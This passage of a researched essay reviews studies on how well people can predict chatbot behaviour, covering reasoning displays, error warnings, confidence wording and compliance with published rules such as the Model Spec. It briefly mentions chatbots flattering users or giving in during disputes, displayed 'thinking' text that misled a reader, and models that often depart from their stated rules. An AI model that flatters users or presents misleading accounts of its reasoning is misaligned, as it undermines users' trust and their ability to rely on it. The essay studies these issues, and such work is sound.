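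Similarly, a user whose request is refused can ask what she would have to change to get an answer, make that change, and see whether the chatbot answers. If its explanation is wrong, she finds out before she relies on it for anything else.

### Watching the model think

Many chatbots show a running text of their reasoning before they reply. This may reveal the reply a few seconds early, but that helps only users who would stop the chatbot before it finished. The text would be more useful if it helped users predict how the chatbot would respond to their next message. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they gave their machine predictors reasoning text as when they gave them explanations written for users.

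Reasoning text may be harder for people to interpret than it looks. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which sentences had affected later ones. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote out their reasoning on simple maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. They turned off randomness in the model's word choice so that only the deletion could change the later sentence.

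In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A reader would naturally trace the later sentence to a different one, which restated the problem, including the 60 metres. Deleting that one made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the number in the problem itself.

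Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions of this kind, choosing from four sentences for each. They also saw what the later sentence would have become. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half agreed on an answer, it was correct only about 40% of the time, so their mistakes weren't just due to carelessness.

This is strong evidence that people misread how one sentence leads to another, but weaker evidence that reasoning text doesn't help them predict answers. Deleting the filler sentence may only have changed the order in which the model mentioned things. Both models solved all the problems correctly, so someone who misjudged every sentence could still have predicted every final answer. The mistakes matter more to a user who wants to know what would change the outcome. If the reasoning before a refusal mentions the dose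 of a drug, she may remove the dose from her question and be refused again because something else caused the refusal.

Visible thinking also changes how people feel about a chatbot. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Before the chatbot replied, two groups saw a short "thinking" text for five seconds, which promised empathy in one group and expert guidance in the other. A control group saw no such text.

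Participants who saw thinking text about empathy rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 in the control group. Those who saw thinking text about expertise gave it 71.6 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7. Yet the researchers used the same instructions to generate replies for every group. The thinking text came from a separate prompt and described the chatbot's values rather than what it was going to write.

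Cox and colleagues did not ask participants to predict replies, but some formed expectations anyway. P207 said the thinking text had suggested "a lot more empathetic and personalised answer" than the one that followed, so in this case the display caused a wrong prediction. Real reasoning text could be more informative, because the model takes that text as input when it generates its reply. But P207 could not tell from the screen whether the text was real reasoning.

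Cox and colleagues also describe an experiment by Göldi and colleagues in which showing a brain icon and statements about what the chatbot believed made people feel more strongly that it had behaved as they expected. As with TalkTuner's questionnaire, this doesn't show that they could have predicted the reply.

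## What other information helps people predict a system?

A user who has noticed that a chatbot keeps getting train times wrong can predict that it will do so again, even if she knows nothing about its internal state. She can also use how sure it sounds, or the rules its developer has published for its behaviour. If she can already predict the system well from this information, displaying its internal state will help her little.

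### Learning where a system goes wrong

An error boundary separates the cases a system gets right from the cases it gets wrong. For example, a medical program might be wrong only about older patients with high blood pressure. A doctor who knows this can overrule the program for those patients without knowing why it makes the mistake.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used an online game to test how easily people learn such boundaries. Objects passed along an assembly line, and a program called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting earned them 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers had chosen at random what counted as a defect, so players couldn't judge the objects themselves and could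 make money only by predicting Marvin's mistakes.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter.

Players did worse when they needed a longer rule to describe Marvin's mistakes, such as "red squares and small circles". They also generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. Players still improved with practice when Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule but never about the others. When it was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, they hardly improved, and only about half chose the best action.

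The payments may partly explain that last result. Accepting a verdict paid off only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. With 15% errors outside the rule, accepting earned one cent on average instead of four, so a cautious player who understood the pattern might still have pressed the button. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

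A chatbot's mistakes are more like those in the hardest version of the game, because they depend partly on chance and on many features of the question. Marvin's players also found out after every round whether they had chosen well, whereas a chatbot user may never discover that an answer was wrong.

Someone who learns when a system fails can sometimes prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers rigged an AI to stop attacking in certain situations. In one case, it stopped if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could position units to lure the enemy elsewhere before switching the AI on.

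### Telling people where it goes wrong

Developers can tell users about these patterns so that users don't have to discover them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested "behaviour descriptions", which state how a system performs on a particular kind of case. For a spam filter, the description might be that it wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails.

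The researchers recruited 225 people and gave each person 30 items from one of three tasks, which were spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a warning on ten items of a kind the AI often got wrong. The AI was a mock-up whose answers were fixed in advance to be correct on 19 of the 20 ordinary items and three of the other ten.

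On reviews and birds, people with the warnings were more accurate than people working alone. They were no better on satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any of the three tasks than that of people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings.

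The warnings clearly helped with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers often copied mistakes that people working alone avoided, and the warnings prevented this.

Participants warned about the AI's errors on certain hotel reviews did not do significantly better on those reviews than people without the warning, although it should have helped just as much. Participants read that the AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A review could only be genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's verdict every time would have been right about four of these five reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to overrule the AI.

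A chatbot has too many uses for its developer to describe every weakness, and a model update can make the descriptions wrong. Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only common or serious failures, in words that are easy to remember. A warning that a chatbot often invents book titles would meet this standard, and users could apply it before seeing a mistake.

### Guessing from a few answers

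Without such descriptions, users have to generalise from the answers they have seen. To study how they do this, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* In each, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

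For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it and trained the language model BERT to predict which ones would. When comparing a pair that changed people's minds with one that didn't, BERT scored the first higher 81% of the time, so people generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds more often than a correct one.

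These generalisations can be reasonable and still fail. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out Claire's position after several members of a football team swapped places. People who saw a correct answer to this question became more confident that the model could solve a nearly identical problem about Alice, but Llama-2 got that one wrong.

A stronger model can mislead people more than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with a single-variable one, whereas she has no reason to trust the first model with calculus. The second model's user may therefore end up with more wrong answers, even though that model can do everything the first can.

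There is little evidence that this happens with real models. Vafa and colleagues estimated how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 ranked first for users who would rely on a model they thought at least 50% likely to be right, but last for users who required 99%. For the latter group, it scored 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392.

At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. The two scores mean that people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it gets wrong, and Alpaca roughly 61%. This small difference might be due to chance, since the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions and used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs instead of asking people about each model. The score also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes.

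Each estimate was based on a single answer, while a regular user may have seen hundreds. That gives her more evidence to generalise from, but only if she noticed which answers were wrong.

### How sure the system sounds

A confidence display such as "90% sure" helps users predict whether a chatbot's answer is right, but not whether the chatbot will refuse the next request or flatter them. Most users have no such display and have to judge the chatbot's confidence from its wording.

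In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgements with the model's probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true". They could get these figures through the companies' programming interfaces, without access to the model's activations.

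Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Questions | Model's probability | People's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
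| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were fairly informative, but the explanations conveyed very little of that information to people. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Participants were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although participants who read long explanations were no better at spotting wrong answers than those who read none.

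The wording in this experiment didn't depend on the model's actual probability. To simulate wording that did, the researchers kept only the cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. For all three models, people's confidence in those cases was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the ordinary explanations. However, no participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its probabilities. People might come to trust such a chatbot's wording more, or stop noticing it.

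Knowing which of the model's answers to doubt didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could use only their own knowledge, which was usually no better than the model's. A user who can look things up would probably benefit more, because she would know which answers to check.

Wording matched to a model's probabilities is a state display, because it puts a reading taken from the model into words. Steyvers and colleagues also scored people's estimates against the correct answers, so their result is better evidence that a reading can help people predict than the result of Karny and colleagues' trait experiment, which was scored against the display's own numbers.

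### Published rules of conduct

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that such documents can help people decide whether and how to use a model. For example, a parent could find out how a model is meant to treat children.

Flat prohibitions help a reader predict a model's behaviour the most. The Model Spec rules out sexual content involving minors, so the reader can expect a refusal however the request is worded. The constitution's instruction that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions helps less, because the reader has to guess what Claude will treat as drastic. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* compares that document to a letter offering Claude wisdom and advice. Such guidance may shape behaviour well without helping an outsider predict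 what the model will do in a particular case.

Some rules depend on information the user can't see. In one of OpenAI's test cases, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Under the Model Spec, the developer's instruction takes priority, so the model should write one. Someone who knew both the rule and the instruction could easily predict this. But users of real products normally can't see the developer's instruction, so even a user who had memorised the whole Model Spec would expect three.

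Rules can also conflict. Researchers at Anthropic gave twelve leading models from four companies scenarios that forced them to trade one value against another, such as social equity against business effectiveness. The models often behaved differently from each other. If a document doesn't rank two values, a reader can't use it to predict which one the model will favour.

A user also has to find the relevant rule. The Model Spec is about 28,000 words long, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), and would take about two hours to read. A language model can search such a text quickly. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model given a constitution to read chose the answer the document called for on 98.3% of 240 test questions. This shows that a written text can settle many cases, but not that a model trained on the text will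 follow it.

People find some rules much easier to apply than others. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026), participants predicted algorithms with 85% accuracy when these were "available, compact, and aligned", and with 54% accuracy when they weren't. Roughly, this means that the algorithm follows an idea people already have, that they think of it as a single idea, and that they would apply it the same way the algorithm does. A rule about replying in haiku probably meets these conditions, but a rule about being helpful without overstepping may not.

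### How often models follow the rules

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations that covered all the Model Spec's policy sections. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the rules. GPT-4o followed them in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, in 87%.

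Someone who understood the rules and always predicted that GPT-5.4 Thinking would follow them would therefore have been right 87% of the time on this test, but couldn't expect the same rate in everyday use. Guo and Wolfe caution that they didn't weight the cases by importance or by how often they occur. They used simple, everyday requests and left out tricks meant to make the model break its rules. They also work for the company that wrote the rules, and one of its models did the grading.

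*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside audit that tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts, produced lower figures. When a company's own model judged whether its replies followed the company's rules, the average compliance rate was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The Google figure may not be a good guide to its current products, because it is based on rules written for an older system, Sparrow, and Chan notes that these may no longer apply. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad replies, so their figures aren't rates for ordinary use.

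Models sometimes scored low because a rule was badly worded. Under OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm, models were supposed to give a disclaimer and generic advice. When they explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down for being too specific. A reader would have predicted these replies correctly by assuming that the chatbot would try to save a life, but not by taking the rule literally.

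A chatbot's rules add information mainly where they depart from what people expect of any well-behaved chatbot. People would already assume that a chatbot should be polite, for example, so they learn nothing from a rule requiring it. Even perfect compliance with the rules therefore wouldn't show that reading them improves predictions. *Constitutional Adherence*, a second-hand summary of a test of Claude models, describes a method that concentrates on 40 areas where the constitution is specific enough to differ from a generic model's default behaviour.

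Those cases would suit an experiment on people, but no one in these tests had to predict a chatbot's replies with and without seeing its rules. The argument for publishing rules therefore depends on how often models follow them, not on evidence that readers make better predictions.

### Behaviour against internal readings

No published experiment appears to have asked people to make the same predictions from a system's past behaviour and from readings of its internal state. Karny and colleagues came closest, since their control group saw only the chatbot's replies. But the comparison was unfair because they scored everyone against the gauge, which that group had not seen.

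The studies measured different outcomes, so comparisons between them are indirect. Bansal and colleagues measured earnings in a game, Cabrera and colleagues measured the accuracy of people working with an AI, and Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people recognised correct answers. A larger effect in one experiment than in another doesn't show which kind of information is more useful.

*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using machine predictors to judge, before a model has written a word, whether its step-by-step reasoning will succeed. A classifier that used the model's internal representations was more accurate on every dataset than BERT, which used the text. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 60% to 76%, and BERT's from about 54% to 69%. The internal representations therefore held information that BERT couldn't get from the text. However, BERT is a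 small, old model, and a stronger model might have found more in the same text.

Information about how other systems behave can also be about as useful for predicting a model as what the model reports about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with predictions made without consulting them, including some based on how other models had behaved. More advanced models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. A user who asks a chatbot how it will respond may therefore get a sensible description of how chatbots in general respond.

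The sycophancy experiment proposed earlier could test this on people by adding a group that sees how often the chatbot gave in during similar disputes, instead of trait scores. If this group predicts the chatbot's behaviour as well as the people with trait scores, a company could publish that record instead of building a gauge. Outsiders could also check the record by starting the same disputes themselves, but they can't check readings taken inside a closed model.
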